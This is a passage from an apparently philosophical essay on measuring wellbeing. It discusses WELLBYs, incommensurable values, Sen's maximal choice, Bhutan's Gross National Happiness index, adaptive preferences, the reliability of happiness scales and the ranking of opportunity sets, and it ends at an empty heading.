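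The argument also applies more easily to a person than to a charity. A charity that ranks programmes by WELLBYs leaves its patients free to pursue whatever they like, and it isn't mad for an eye hospital to treat only eyes. Rawls did explain why a single measure is also tempting in public life. Anyone who wants to maximise the total good of many people needs a way to compare one person's good with another's, and agreeable feeling seems to provide one. His own theory also needs a common measure, and compares people's prospects using an index of "primary goods", such as income, which people want whatever their other aims.

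### Several goods on one scale

Whether there are several goods is a separate question from whether they fit on one scale. The planner who valued a world at *x* + *y*, happiness plus beauty, recognised two goods and put them on one scale. Mill counted only pleasure as good, but thought some pleasures so superior that no quantity of a lower one could replace them.

A pluralist who measures several goods on one scale can maximise their weighted sum, and Karnofsky's warning about maximising applies to that sum as it does to happiness. Including a good in the sum doesn't guarantee that any of it will be produced. Suppose a planner has 5 units of resources, each of which can produce one unit of either happiness or beauty, and weights happiness at 1.1 and beauty at 1. To maximise the sum, the planner will spend everything on happiness, for a score of 5.5, and produce no beauty, despite valuing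 it almost as much.

If the planner multiplies the amounts of happiness and beauty instead of adding them, the best plan is 2.5 units of each, and a world without beauty scores zero however much happiness it contains. To choose between adding and multiplying, we have to judge whether happiness can make up for a complete absence of beauty, and we can't settle that with statistics.

Measuring people's options instead of their happiness doesn't remove the difficulty of deciding what to do when several things matter. *Beyond Welfarism* (2021), a study of the capability approach, concludes that any promising alternative to judging policies by utility needs further work on how to apply value pluralism, the view that more than one thing is valuable in itself.

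### Does every choice set a price?

Besides arguing that donors need a common unit, defenders of a single scale can argue that pluralists already have one, whether or not they admit it. If a council funds an archive instead of a clinic that would have produced 500 more WELLBYs, it has treated the archive as worth at least that much. Economists have also proved that if a person can rank every pair of options consistently, and the rankings meet some technical conditions, there is a function that gives a higher number to whichever option the person prefers.

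Rawls answered that such a function only records the results of deliberation, so it is no use to someone still trying to decide. The theorem also assumes that the person can rank every pair of options, which many pluralists deny.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The usual test is to improve one of them slightly. Suppose a young woman can't rank a career as a lawyer against one as a clarinettist. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £100 a year would make law the better option. It probably wouldn't, so they don't seem to be equal.

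One objection is that she may not know which career is better. Her indecision would then come from her lack of knowledge, not from anything about the careers themselves, and £100 wouldn't resolve it. This is hard to rule out for careers, because so much depends on an unknown future, but it is less convincing when we know both things well. The philosopher Ruth Chang compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Few people think that one was more creative than the other, or that they were exactly equal, and more facts about their lives seem unlikely to help.

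Chang thinks we can still compare Mozart and Michelangelo. Her argument uses a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone hopeless. Mozart was clearly more creative than the hopeless sculptor, so if we couldn't compare him with Michelangelo, one small step along the series would have to make comparison possible, which would be strange. She therefore thinks the two are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. For someone making a decision, parity and incommensurability have much the same effect, because in both cases a small improvement to one option needn't settle the choice.

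Raz also denied that a choice always reveals a price. People spend a month away from their husbands or wives to do well-paid work, yet many would be insulted by an offer of the same money simply to stay away. He thought that refusing to measure companionship and money on one scale is part of being a friend or a spouse. He seems right about friendship, but his argument is less help to a health minister, who has no such relationship with the clinic or the archive and has to divide a budget between them every year.

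### Choosing when no option is best

Amartya Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) explained how to choose rationally with an incomplete ranking. We often have to act before we have made up our minds, which Sen called "decisional inescapability". His example was Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't choose between two haystacks. If the donkey can't rank the haystacks, it can't show that either is best. But eating from either is better than starving, so it should pick one.

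Sen called an option *optimal* if it is at least as good as every alternative, and *maximal* if no alternative is better. Every optimal option is maximal, but when some pairs of options can't be ranked, a maximal option need not be optimal.

Suppose the town's council can afford one of three plans, and cares about both life satisfaction and historical knowledge. It thinks saving a thousand documents is worth between 10 and 30 WELLBYs, but can't narrow this down.

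| Plan | WELLBYs | Documents saved | Total value at 10 WELLBYs per thousand | Total value at 30 WELLBYs per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Archive | 100 | 20,000 | 300 | 700 |
| Cheap storage | 100 | 15,000 | 250 | 550 |

Sen has long favoured calling one option better than another only when every reasonable weighting agrees. By that standard, the archive beats cheap storage. The clinic beats the archive at the lower weight but loses to it at the higher one, so the council can't rank them. It can't rank the clinic against cheap storage either. No plan is optimal, but the clinic and the archive are both maximal, so the council may choose either, but not cheap storage. Even if the clinic produced 510 WELLBYs, the council still couldn't rank it against the archive, because the archive would be ahead at one end of the range of weights and behind at the other.

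Gray's *Optimization and Maximization* gives a starker example, in which someone can save a life, win some money or win more money. The larger prize is better than the smaller one, but if the person can't rank either prize against saving the life, saving the life and taking the larger prize are both maximal.

"Maximising" in Sen's sense means only that we never choose an option when a better one is available. This doesn't require a single quantity to maximise, and it doesn't force the council to give up the archive for a tiny gain in satisfaction. Sen's account also lets people care about how a choice comes about. A guest at a garden party may be glad to sit in the most comfortable chair if the host leads them to it, but wouldn't run across the lawn to get it. Similarly, councillors might accept the loss of the archive if residents voted for it, but not want to close it on their own authority.

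A careless council can still lose out. Suppose it has agreed to build the clinic that produces 510 WELLBYs. It switches to the archive, which is no worse, and then to a clinic that produces 500, which is no worse than the archive. Sen's rule allowed each switch, but the council has given up 10 WELLBYs for nothing. It can avoid this by refusing any plan that is worse than one it has already turned down, but a newly elected council may not know or care what the last one turned down.

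### Separate indicators

Governments can also publish a dashboard, which shows several indicators without combining them into one number. In *Counting What Counts* (2026), the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators to complement gross domestic product, the total value of what a country produces. These include measures of life satisfaction, loneliness, homicide, air pollution, the share of wealth held by the richest 1%, and biodiversity.

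The group listed natural capital separately so that a country couldn't hide the destruction of its forests behind growth in other kinds of wealth. It also thought that some wrongs, such as torture and forced disappearances, shouldn't be put on any numerical scale, and it recommended institutional safeguards and qualitative monitoring alongside the numbers.

The group recognised the main weakness of its proposal, which is that a dashboard can't show whether the country is better off overall when one indicator rises and another falls. This will nearly always happen. If 31 indicators moved independently and each was as likely to rise as to fall, the chance that all would move in the same direction would be about one in a billion. Real indicators often move together, but a policy that improves some and worsens none will still be rare. Without any weights, Sen's rule would therefore exclude very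 few policies.

For this reason the group also recommended developing a small number of headline figures, but its members could not agree on any. They described two possibilities. One adjusts household income up or down for inequality, and the other also lowers the result if a country falls short in areas such as health or the environment. The group pointed out that even combining income with inequality requires a judgement about how much a society dislikes inequality. According to the United Nations (2026), member states questioned the experts about the report in June 2026 and then discussed the scope of future negotiations.

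A dashboard also lets ministers boast about whichever indicators went up. A headline figure makes that harder, but it puts the weights inside a formula that few voters will ever read. With a dashboard, politicians have to argue openly about which losses are acceptable. That helps a government, which has to answer to voters anyway, but it helps a charity evaluator with a thousand programmes to rank much less.

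### Minimum standards in Bhutan

Another approach is to set a minimum for each good and try to bring everyone up to it, as Martha Nussbaum proposed for her central capabilities. But a list of minimums doesn't show which ones to meet when a government can afford only some of them. Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index deals with this by combining minimums with weights.

Ura, Alkire and colleagues (2023), in *GNH 2022*, explain the method. The index covers nine domains: psychological wellbeing, health, education, time use, culture, governance, community, ecology and living standards. Each carries a ninth of the total weight, which its indicators share, making 33 indicators in all. Interviewers find out whether each person has enough of each one. Enough schooling means six years, for example, enough sleep means eight hours a night, and enough life satisfaction means at least 19 on a scale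 from 5 to 25. A person who has enough in at least 66% of the indicators, by weight, counts as happy. The index is then

GNH = *H* + (1 − *H*) × *A*,

where *H* is the share of people who are happy and *A* is the average share of the weighted indicators in which everyone else has enough.

In 2022, interviewers spoke to 11,052 people aged 15 and over, and 48.1% counted as happy. The rest had enough in an average of 57.9% of the indicators, so the index was 0.481 + 0.519 × 0.579, or about 0.781, up from 0.743 in 2010 and 0.756 in 2015. No newer national results have appeared, but the United Nations University plans to pilot an adapted version outside Bhutan, according to BBS's *Workshop explores global alliance for GNH-inspired development* (2026).

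"Happy" here is a technical term. The Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative's *Gross National Happiness* describes the index as reflecting general wellbeing and not just a psychological ranking. Life satisfaction carries only a twenty-seventh of the total weight, so a dissatisfied person can easily count as happy.

The 66% rule allows for different ways of living. One indicator concerns Driglam Namzha, Bhutan's traditional code of etiquette, and people pass only if they call it important and think its practice is getting stronger. Just 31% passed in 2022. Someone who thinks the code is outdated can still count as happy if they have enough of other things, which partly answers the charge that the state is imposing its own values.

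But the same rule can hide large failures. A person who fails every indicator for health, psychological wellbeing and living standards still has two thirds of the total weight, and so counts as happy. If a happy person goes from having enough in 80% of the indicators to having enough in 67%, the index doesn't change.

The index would also be a poor target to maximise. Suppose a programme raises someone's life satisfaction above the minimum, which adds 3.7 percentage points to their score. If they had enough in 64% of the indicators before, they now count as fully happy, and their contribution to the index rises from 0.64 to 1. If they had enough in only 30%, it rises from 0.30 to about 0.34. A government maximising the index would raise it almost ten times as much by helping the person who was already better off.

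Ura and colleagues publish results for each indicator as well as the total, which makes such problems easier to notice. Bhutan's index rose between 2015 and 2022, mainly because housing, income, schooling, services, literacy and positive emotions improved. The total alone does not show that mental health, healthy days, and cultural and political participation got worse over the same period (Centre for Bhutan & GNH Studies, *Launch of the 2022 GNH Index Results*, 2023).

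### Good enough, and needless loss

The economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in the 1950s to describe how people decide when information takes time and effort to gather. A house-hunter might decide what would be good enough and take the first house that meets that standard, because viewing every house in the city would take years. A maximiser who took the search time into account could do the same. The harder case is someone who knows about a better option, could have it without spending more time, effort or money, and settles for less.

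Suppose the town's council regards an average life satisfaction of 6.3 as enough. It can choose plan A, which raises the average to 6.4, or plan C, which costs the same and raises it to 6.5. Both keep the archive. Satisficing permits the council to choose plan A, although residents would be less satisfied on average than under plan C and nobody would be better off. The philosopher Ben Bradley argued in 2006 that satisficing also permits people to prevent good outcomes for no reason. If volunteers were about to raise the average from 6.4 to 6.5, the council could stop them, because 6.4 is already enough.

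The council can avoid this by combining a minimum with Sen's rule. It first sets aside every plan that falls below 6.3. It then rejects any remaining plan if another is better in some respect and worse in none. Plan C now rules out plan A. But if the only alternative is plan B, which reaches 6.5 by destroying the archive, the council may still choose plan A, because plan B is worse in one respect. It doesn't need to know exactly how many WELLBYs the archive is worth.

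However, this works only if the council has listed the archive among the things it cares about. If life satisfaction is the only item on its list, Sen's rule requires plan B, whereas a council that stopped at 6.3 could still choose plan A. A satisficer's freedom to accept less than the maximum lets it waste opportunities, but also lets it protect things that nobody remembered to list.

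## Can people report being satisfied while being badly off?

Bhutan's officials count anyone with less than six years of schooling as lacking education, whether or not that person minds. Researchers who measure only life satisfaction won't notice the missing schooling unless it lowers people's ratings. It may not, because people often stop wanting what they can't have. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants and expectations that have shrunk to fit poor circumstances.

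The social theorist Jon Elster made the idea well known in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Since the fox no longer wants the grapes, he doesn't feel deprived. Elster contrasted him with someone who deliberately learns to want less, as a Stoic might. The fox's taste changed without his choosing it, only because the old one was frustrating. Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society when that society may have shaped those wants by limiting what people could get.

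Amartya Sen applied a similar idea to lasting poverty. Landless labourers, or wives with no say in their own households, can't grieve all the time, so they learn to enjoy small things and to want only what they are likely to get. He cites a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Widowers often complained of poor health and widows hardly ever did, but Sen did not conclude that the widows were healthier.

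### How aid would pass them over

Suppose a charity can work in either a village or a mill town. In the village, girls leave school at ten and women need their husbands' permission to see a doctor. Their mothers lived the same way, and the women rate their lives at 6 on average. In the town, women finished secondary school and expected office jobs, but the mill closed and they rate their lives at 4. If the charity helps the least satisfied, it will choose the town. If the village women began to expect more, their ratings might fall to 3, and the charity would choose the village instead, although nothing else in the women's lives had got worse.

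Charities that count WELLBYs look for the largest gain in satisfaction, not the lowest rating, so a rating of 6 doesn't rule anyone out. But low expectations can also make the gain smaller. A programme that helps women to own land might raise ratings by 0.6 points in the town but only 0.1 in the village, where few women have thought of owning any. At the same cost per person, the programme would produce six times as many WELLBYs in the town. Schooling might lower the village women's ratings by showing them what they had missed. Someone who wanted only to maximise ratings would then have a reason not to raise the women's expectations.

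Ryan Briggs objected that aid based on such ratings depends partly on people's ability to imagine a better life. A hedonist can reply that the village women really do feel better than the women in the town, who therefore need help more. The Happier Lives Institute staff member who answered Briggs went further, and argued that the word "discrimination" would be meaningless if discrimination had no effect on people's subjective wellbeing. That seems too strong, because a law that bars women from owning land discriminates against them however they feel about it. But we can fairly ask how often people in bad conditions report being satisfied. Afghans give their lives the lowest ratings in the World Happiness Report, so people in terrible conditions don't reliably report being satisfied.

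### American women since the 1970s

Briggs's main real-world example was the United States in the 1970s, when women reported being happier than men. He doubted that this was a reason to help men first, because women lacked many important capabilities that men had.

The figures come from Stevenson and Wolfers (2009), who used the General Social Survey. It asks American adults whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". Stevenson and Wolfers analysed 45,452 answers from 1972 to 2006, adjusting for changes in the order of the questions.

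| | 1972 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Share "very happy", women compared with men | 4 points higher | 1 point lower |
| Share "not too happy", women compared with men | 1 point lower | 1 point higher |
| Where the median woman would rank among the men of 1972 | 53.3rd percentile | 48.8th percentile |

Women became less happy both in absolute terms and relative to men, whose happiness hardly changed. Their fall relative to men was about an eighth of a standard deviation. Stevenson and Wolfers calculated that the unemployment rate would have to rise by about 8.5 percentage points to lower happiness as much. They found similar declines among mothers with jobs and mothers at home, and among married and divorced women. In the European Union, by contrast, both sexes became happier, but men gained more.

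In 1972, American women rated themselves slightly happier than men did, even though lenders could still refuse a woman credit because she was married. A policy of helping the less happy sex would therefore have favoured men. The gap was too small for a sensible government to act on but, more worryingly, nobody could have guessed from the ratings that women had fewer rights.

Stevenson and Wolfers did not claim to know why women's happiness fell. Women may have started comparing themselves with men instead of with other women, or the women's movement may have raised expectations faster than society could meet them. Women with both jobs and families may be judging more parts of their lives when asked how happy they are. Or women may have changed how they answer the question. Surveys of how people spend their time show total working hours falling about equally for both sexes, which counts against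 the popular explanation that women took on paid work and kept all the housework. However, Stevenson and Wolfers cite an estimate by the economist Alan Krueger that men's daily activities became more pleasant on balance between 1966 and 2005, while women's did not.

Other researchers dispute how large or lasting the decline was. *'Paradoxical' decline?* used a different survey and found that men's and women's life satisfaction fell by similar amounts between 1985 and 2005. *The paradox that didn't hold*, an anonymous online analysis and so weaker evidence, extends the General Social Survey figures to 2024 and finds that the gap between the sexes has hovered around zero since the early 2000s. It also confirms women's lead in the 1970s, which is the part Briggs's example relies on.

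Bond and Lang (2018), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, showed that the decline in women's happiness relative to men's depends partly on how we turn the three answers into amounts of happiness. If differences among unhappy people are somewhat larger than the usual method assumes, the decline is no longer statistically significant. Turning it into a rise requires a much more extreme assumption. Bond and Lang thought it equally plausible that women's progress led them to judge their happiness by a higher standard, but they could not test this with a scale of only three answers.

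Briggs thinks women value the freedoms they have gained since the 1970s, so he predicted that they would refuse to go back, and he called it paternalistic to tell them they are mistaken. His critic replied that a poll on this would suffer from the errors people make when they predict their own feelings. If ratings have fallen, we should look for the causes rather than dismiss the figures by assuming that life has improved. Losses that nobody has noticed might have cancelled out real gains.

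The critic is right that the decline needs an explanation, and Krueger's estimate shows that looking for one can be worthwhile. Refusing to go back could also reflect status quo bias, as refusing the experience machine may. But we could find the cause of the decline and still not know which decade was better for women. Suppose we learned that women were less satisfied in 2006 because they expected equal pay and didn't get it. Lowering their expectations might return their ratings to the 1972 level, but few people would call that an improvement.

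### What people get used to

Psychologists call the return of people's feelings towards their earlier level after a change hedonic adaptation. Frey and Stutzer (2008), in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?*, cite a 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues in which people paralysed in accidents eventually reported being only a little less happy than before, and lottery winners not much happier.

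Later research that followed the same people over time found that recovery depends on what happened to them. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee studied disability in Britain in 2008. According to Frey and Stutzer, they found that life satisfaction almost fully recovered within two years of a moderate disability, but not after a severe one. Bond and Lang say the study found only partial recovery in both cases. This is closer to Oswald and Powdthavee's own summary, which puts recovery at roughly 30% to 50% of the loss, depending on the severity of the disability.

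People recover less well from losing a job. Richard Lucas and colleagues followed more than 24,000 Germans for 15 years and reported in 2004 that those who became unemployed did not, on average, return to their earlier satisfaction, even after finding new work. People seem not to get used to poverty at all. In 2016 Andrew Clark and colleagues used data on nearly 54,000 people in Germany and found that satisfaction fell when people became poor and stayed low while they remained poor.

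People also adapt to good changes. According to Frey and Stutzer, at least two thirds of the benefit of a rise in income disappears after about a year, because people start to want more. People who marry end up only a little more satisfied than they were before the run-up to the wedding.

The German results suggest that poor people's life satisfaction ratings reflect their poverty, which is reassuring for aid based on those ratings. But the results mostly describe people who became poor after being better off. Sen was worried about people who had been poor all their lives, and a study can't measure a fall in someone's satisfaction if it was never higher.

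Frey and Stutzer also point out that adaptation raises questions happiness data can't answer. Suppose two people suffer the same injury in a car accident, and one adapts well while the other stays miserable. Should a court award less to the one who adapted? If the only aim is to maximise happiness, the money should go wherever it raises happiness most, but many people would think the same injury deserves the same compensation.

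### Three explanations for a high rating

A woman in the upland village who rates her life at 8 may be well off in ways that a visitor overlooks, with a loving family and a strong faith. She may use the scale differently, and be no more satisfied than a woman elsewhere who answers 6. Or she may be as satisfied as her answer suggests, but only because she has stopped hoping for anything better.

People use "lowering one's standards" to describe both using a satisfaction scale differently and wanting less, so the two are easily confused. If someone only lowers their standard for reporting an 8, their score can rise without their feeling any better, which is a measurement error. But someone who becomes satisfied with less really can feel better, and the resulting rise in their score is not an error.

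Bond and Lang looked for such errors in a British survey with a seven-point scale. Among people who became disabled during the survey, they compared the years with a disability to the years without one. They then estimated, in arbitrary units, how satisfied people had to be to give each answer. They assumed that people used the bottom of the scale in the same way throughout.

| Answer | Satisfaction needed in years without a disability | Satisfaction needed in years with a disability |
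|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 3.61 | 3.44 |
| 6 or more | 5.50 | 4.93 |
| 7 | 7.73 | 6.74 |

A person whose satisfaction was 7.0 in these units would answer 7 if disabled and 6 if not. If these estimates are right, ratings understate how much disability harms people, and some of their apparent recovery is only a change in how they answer. The estimates also depend on assuming that satisfaction follows a bell curve.

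People across a whole country can also change how they use the scale. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) argue that people keep reinterpreting the scale as the world around them changes, so if someone gives the same rating two years running, we can't tell whether their satisfaction has stayed the same or their scale has changed. They therefore combine people's current ratings with their ratings of the past. Suppose a man rated his life at 6 in 2015 and at 6 again in 2025, but now says that his life in 2015 was a 4. On the scale he uses today, his satisfaction has risen by two points.

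After correcting for changes in how people use the rating scale, Prati and Senik found that Americans' wellbeing rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, although the uncorrected ratings showed no such rise. They think such changes also help to explain why Ukrainians report about the same life satisfaction as before the war. The method relies on memory, so it may exaggerate progress if people remember the past as worse than it felt.

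*The comparability of subjective scales*, published by the Happier Lives Institute, suggests that people use scales in similar ways because they want interviewers to understand them, and so interpret the numbers as they expect others to. This is plausible among people with similar lives. It is less clear what the woman in the village would assume, especially if the interviewer used the Cantril ladder, where the top step is the best possible life *for her*. If she can't imagine much beyond her present life, she may rate it near the top.

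When a badly off woman reports being satisfied, better surveys could show whether she uses the rating scale differently from other people, but not whether satisfaction that depends on low expectations makes her life go well. A hedonist will say it does, for as long as she feels good. Sen would also want to know whether she can read and whether she can see a doctor when she is ill.

### Can we add the answers up?

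Even if everyone used the scale in the same way, the steps on it might not be equal. Suppose everyone in one town is "pretty happy", while in another town half the people are "very happy" and half are "not too happy". If we score the answers 1, 2 and 3, both towns average 2. But we can't tell from the answers alone whether the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" is the same size as the step below it. If it is larger, the divided town is happier on average, and if it is smaller, the other town is.

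In a 2019 journal article, Bond and Lang argued that this affects nearly all comparisons of average happiness, because the conditions for ranking two groups without further assumptions are unlikely ever to hold. In the appendix, they re-examined nine well-known areas of research and found none in which the conclusion followed from the answers alone. For example, they compared 59 countries using a survey from 2010 to 2014. Nigeria came fifth on the usual assumption. When they greatly increased the assumed differences among happy people, it came first, and when they did the same among unhappy people, it came last. Nigerians also seemed to call themselves "very happy" at a lower level of happiness than most other people.

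One solution is to compare medians, as *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) recommends, because the person in the middle stays in the middle however we space the answers. But medians can't be used to count WELLBYs, which requires adding up everyone's gains. That treats a rise from 3 to 5 as equal to a rise from 8 to 10, which is right only if the steps on the scale are equal.

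Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, defended these measures by showing that they predict what people do. They followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, Britain and Australia. People who gave lower ratings to their jobs, partners or neighbourhoods were more likely to leave them later. The relationship was close to a straight line, as we would expect if the steps on the rating scale were roughly equal. A single rating also predicted behaviour better than a person's economic and social characteristics combined.

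Kaiser said in Oxford Sparks' *Feelings 'ratings' are highly predictive of future behaviour* that nobody knew whether the ratings would also predict behaviour in low- and middle-income countries, where charities most often use them to choose programmes. Evidence that people who give low ratings tend to leave also can't reveal adaptive preferences. A wife who has learned to expect little will rate her marriage highly and stay in it, which fits the pattern.

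The most thorough study of unequal steps is Kaiser and Lepinteur's *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2026). They asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to place the numbers from 0 to 10 along a line, spacing them to match how they had understood the scale. Those who passed checks on attention and understanding averaged about 0.17 on a measure where 0 means equal steps and 1 means a single step covers the whole scale. Over a third of this group said they wanted the steps exactly equal.

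Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. If the steps between points on the wellbeing scale could be any size, about 60% of the estimates could change sign, so that something that seemed to raise wellbeing would seem to lower it. If the steps were about as unequal as people reported, about 25% could. But this almost never happened to main findings that were originally statistically significant.

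The size of an effect is much less certain than its direction. Kaiser and Lepinteur used American data to calculate how much extra income would make up for being unemployed. The answer was about $226,000 a year if the steps on the satisfaction scale are equal, but could be anything from $186,000 to $312,000 if they are unequal to a plausible degree. This uncertainty is a serious problem for governments that use life satisfaction to put prices on things, but it doesn't undermine the claim that unemployment makes people less satisfied. The calculation also leaves open whether the village woman's 8 means the same as an 8 in London.

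### When happiness becomes a target

Frey and Stutzer argue that even if researchers solved all these problems, the figures would become unreliable once a government made them its goal. They cite Goodhart's law and argue that politicians would manipulate the figures and citizens would stop answering honestly.

Governments have manipulated other statistics. Some have taken the long-term unemployed out of the unemployment figures, and Frey and Stutzer name Greece and Italy among the countries that used accounting tricks to meet the budget rules for joining the euro. *Subjective Well-Being and Policy* (Frey and Gallus, 2013) describes how a government could do the same with happiness. It could leave prisoners out of the survey and include tourists, or try harder to reach non-respondents in prosperous areas. It could also reorder the questions or switch to a more flattering measure.

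Frey and Gallus expect left-wing people living under a right-wing government to say they are less happy than they are, and the government's supporters to exaggerate their happiness. They lose nothing by lying, since nobody can check.

The evidence for these worries is indirect. Neither paper documents a government falsifying a happiness index or shows that people answered differently once happiness became an official goal. *Happiness and Public Policy* (Stutzer, 2019) restated both worries a decade later. Some methods of manipulating an index would work, because changes in question order have affected answers in the General Social Survey. However, Bhutan's researchers published the declines that the rise in their index concealed, which a government determined to look good might have hidden.

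The prediction about citizens is the weaker one. One person's answer barely changes a national average, so most people have little reason to lie, although some may enjoy protesting. The incentive to lie would be much stronger if a charity gave money to the households that reported the lowest satisfaction, because a family that knew the rule could gain a lot by answering 2 instead of 5.

Frey and Stutzer still want governments to measure happiness. They would publish several indicators and let voters and politicians argue about them, instead of giving officials one number to maximise. Frey and Gallus add that a government would find it harder to rig many figures than one.

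## What would it mean to maximise people's options?

A woman who expects little may rate her life highly and still need her husband's permission to see a doctor. Briggs prefers capabilities to happiness scores partly because low expectations can't hide the lack of an option, such as being well nourished. But as Briggs concedes, Sen proposed capabilities as the basis for comparing people's lives, not as something to maximise. Sen could therefore leave many pairs of lives unranked. Anyone who wants to maximise people's capabilities has to explain what makes one set of options larger or better than another.

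### How options combine

Briggs's example has two functionings, being a parent and being employed. A woman who can combine them freely has four lives to choose from: children and a job, children only, a job only, or neither. If nobody will employ mothers, she can still have children or a job, but not both, so her capability set shrinks from four combinations to three.

Each additional functioning that combines freely with the others doubles the number of combinations. Ten functionings give 1,024, and twenty give more than a million. A person's capability set can contain any selection of these combinations, so the number of possible sets grows much faster. Two functionings allow 15 sets, three allow 255, and ten allow a number with 309 digits. Nobody could rank all of these one by one, so a maximiser needs a rule for ranking them.

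Some options also depend on what other people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two spouses who could each take a demanding job, provided the other looks after the children. A government that added up everyone's options would count both jobs, even though the couple can take only one of them.

### Counting

The simplest rule is to count the options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) worked out what we would have to assume for this to be the right measure of freedom. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* they compared menus, meaning sets of options from which a person will choose exactly one. (For capabilities, each option on the menu is a whole combination of functionings.) They proposed three axioms:

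1. Any two menus with only one option each offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
2. A menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing an option that both contain, doesn't change how they rank.

Suppose Ann can teach or farm, and Ben can drive or cook. By axiom 1, a menu with only teaching offers as much freedom as one with only driving. By axiom 3, this still holds if we add farming to both, so "teach or farm" offers as much freedom as "drive or farm". Axiom 1 also implies that farming alone offers as much freedom as cooking alone. If we add driving to both, axiom 3 implies that "drive or farm" offers as much freedom as "drive or cook". So Ann and Ben are equally free. The same steps work for longer menus, so all menus of the same length offer equal freedom.

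Longer menus also rank above shorter ones. By axiom 2, "teach or farm" ranks above "teach". Adding nursing to both preserves the order, so "teach, farm or nurse" ranks above "teach or nurse". Since all menus of two options are equal, any three options rank above any two. The axioms therefore imply that menus should be ranked only by their number of options, which Pattanaik and Xu themselves called a "naive principle".

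Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, relaxed the axioms to find out which of them produces this result. If an extra option may leave freedom unchanged instead of always increasing it, only one other ranking becomes possible, in which all menus are equal. If we also drop the part of axiom 3 about removing options, we can count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. None of these rankings depends on how good the options are. Axiom 1 excludes quality, because under it a person whose only option is a fulfilling career is no freer than one whose only option is forced labour.

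That is defensible if we want to know how much choice people have, since neither of these people has any. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, distinguishes the extent of freedom from its value, and counting options is a much better measure of extent. Briggs needs to know the value because he wants to improve people's welfare. Sen objects to counting because three dreadful options are not as good as three splendid ones, and this objection is decisive against maximising the count for people's benefit.

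Counting options also gives too much weight to trivial differences. Pattanaik and Xu recognised this, according to *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025), and gave the example of offering someone a red car when they could already choose a blue one. They later proposed grouping similar options and counting the groups. In *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025) compare a person who has ten ways of walking to work with one who can either walk or cycle. Simple counting favours the first person by ten to two, while counting groups favours the second by two to one. But grouping doesn't answer Sen's objection, because three dreadful options can be different enough to count as three groups.

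### The value of keeping options open

Economists have usually taken the opposite view, that a set of options is worth exactly as much as the best option in it. A person would then be no worse off if every option except the one they choose disappeared. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) keeps the economists' approach but gives a reason to want more than one option. People often choose a set of options before they know what they will want from it, so a second good option is useful in case they turn out not to want the first.

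In Kreps's formula, we take each taste the person might turn out to have, find the best option on the menu for that taste, and add up the results. If we write the probabilities separately, the value of a menu *M* is

*V*(*M*) = Σ *p*(*t*) × max *u*(*x*, *t*),

where *p*(*t*) is the probability of taste *t*, *u*(*x*, *t*) is the value of option *x* to someone with that taste, and "max" selects the best option in *M*.

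Foster's paper describes a graduate called Jill who can't decide between teaching and civil engineering. Suppose she is equally likely to end up preferring either. If she prefers teaching, teaching will be worth 10 to her and engineering 4. If she prefers engineering, engineering will be worth 8 and teaching 4. She could also work in a call centre, which will be worth 3 either way.

| Menu | Number of options | Kreps's value |
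|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 1 | ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7 |
| Engineering | 1 | ½ × 4 + ½ × 8 = 6 |
| Teaching or engineering | 2 | ½ × 10 + ½ × 8 = 9 |
| Teaching, engineering or call centre | 3 | ½ × 10 + ½ × 8 = 9 |

Having both careers open is worth more than having either alone, because Jill can find out which she prefers before choosing. The call centre adds nothing, because she would never choose it. If she already knew that she preferred teaching, engineering would add nothing either, so both menus would be worth 10.

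In an earlier paper, *Notes on Effective Freedom* (1993), Foster connected this approach with counting. He ranked one menu above another only when it was at least as good for every taste the person might have. Unchosen options have no value if there is just one possible taste. If the person might have any taste, the method can produce Pattanaik and Xu's rule, in which every option has the same value. Counting therefore makes most sense when we know nothing about what someone will want, but we usually know something, such as that hardly anyone wants to starve.

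### Options that people never take

Briggs thinks options can be valuable even when people are certain not to take them. He imagines a girl whose domineering parents insist that she become a doctor and control her schooling to make sure of it. She happens to want to be a doctor, so she doesn't mind. Another girl has parents who will support whatever she chooses, and she chooses the same school, activities and career. Both girls got what they wanted, but Briggs thinks the second was much better off. He also thinks a city where women can safely walk at night is better than one where they can't, even if no woman wants to go out.

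Kreps's formula can explain part of this. Women who never plan to walk at night may have to in an emergency, and a girl who at ten wants to be a doctor may not want to at eighteen. If we suppose that their wishes will never change, the formula gives no value to the extra options. A hedonist or desire theorist can then say that our preference for the freer girl's life is a habit from ordinary cases, where wishes do change.

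Sen's reply, which doesn't depend on uncertainty, is that removing an option can change what people do even if their behaviour looks the same, as with fasting and starving. In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) added that he might choose *The Times* over other newspapers, but that if the government banned the others, he might prefer another paper, or perhaps none. Under the ban, reading *The Times* would no longer mean choosing it over other papers.

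The newspaper and fasting examples are convincing because the missing option changes the meaning of what remains, but many missing options don't have this effect. If a shop stops selling a washing liquid I would never have bought, washing my clothes means the same to me as before. Sen's argument gives us a reason to value some unused options, but we still have to judge which ones.

### Weighting by value

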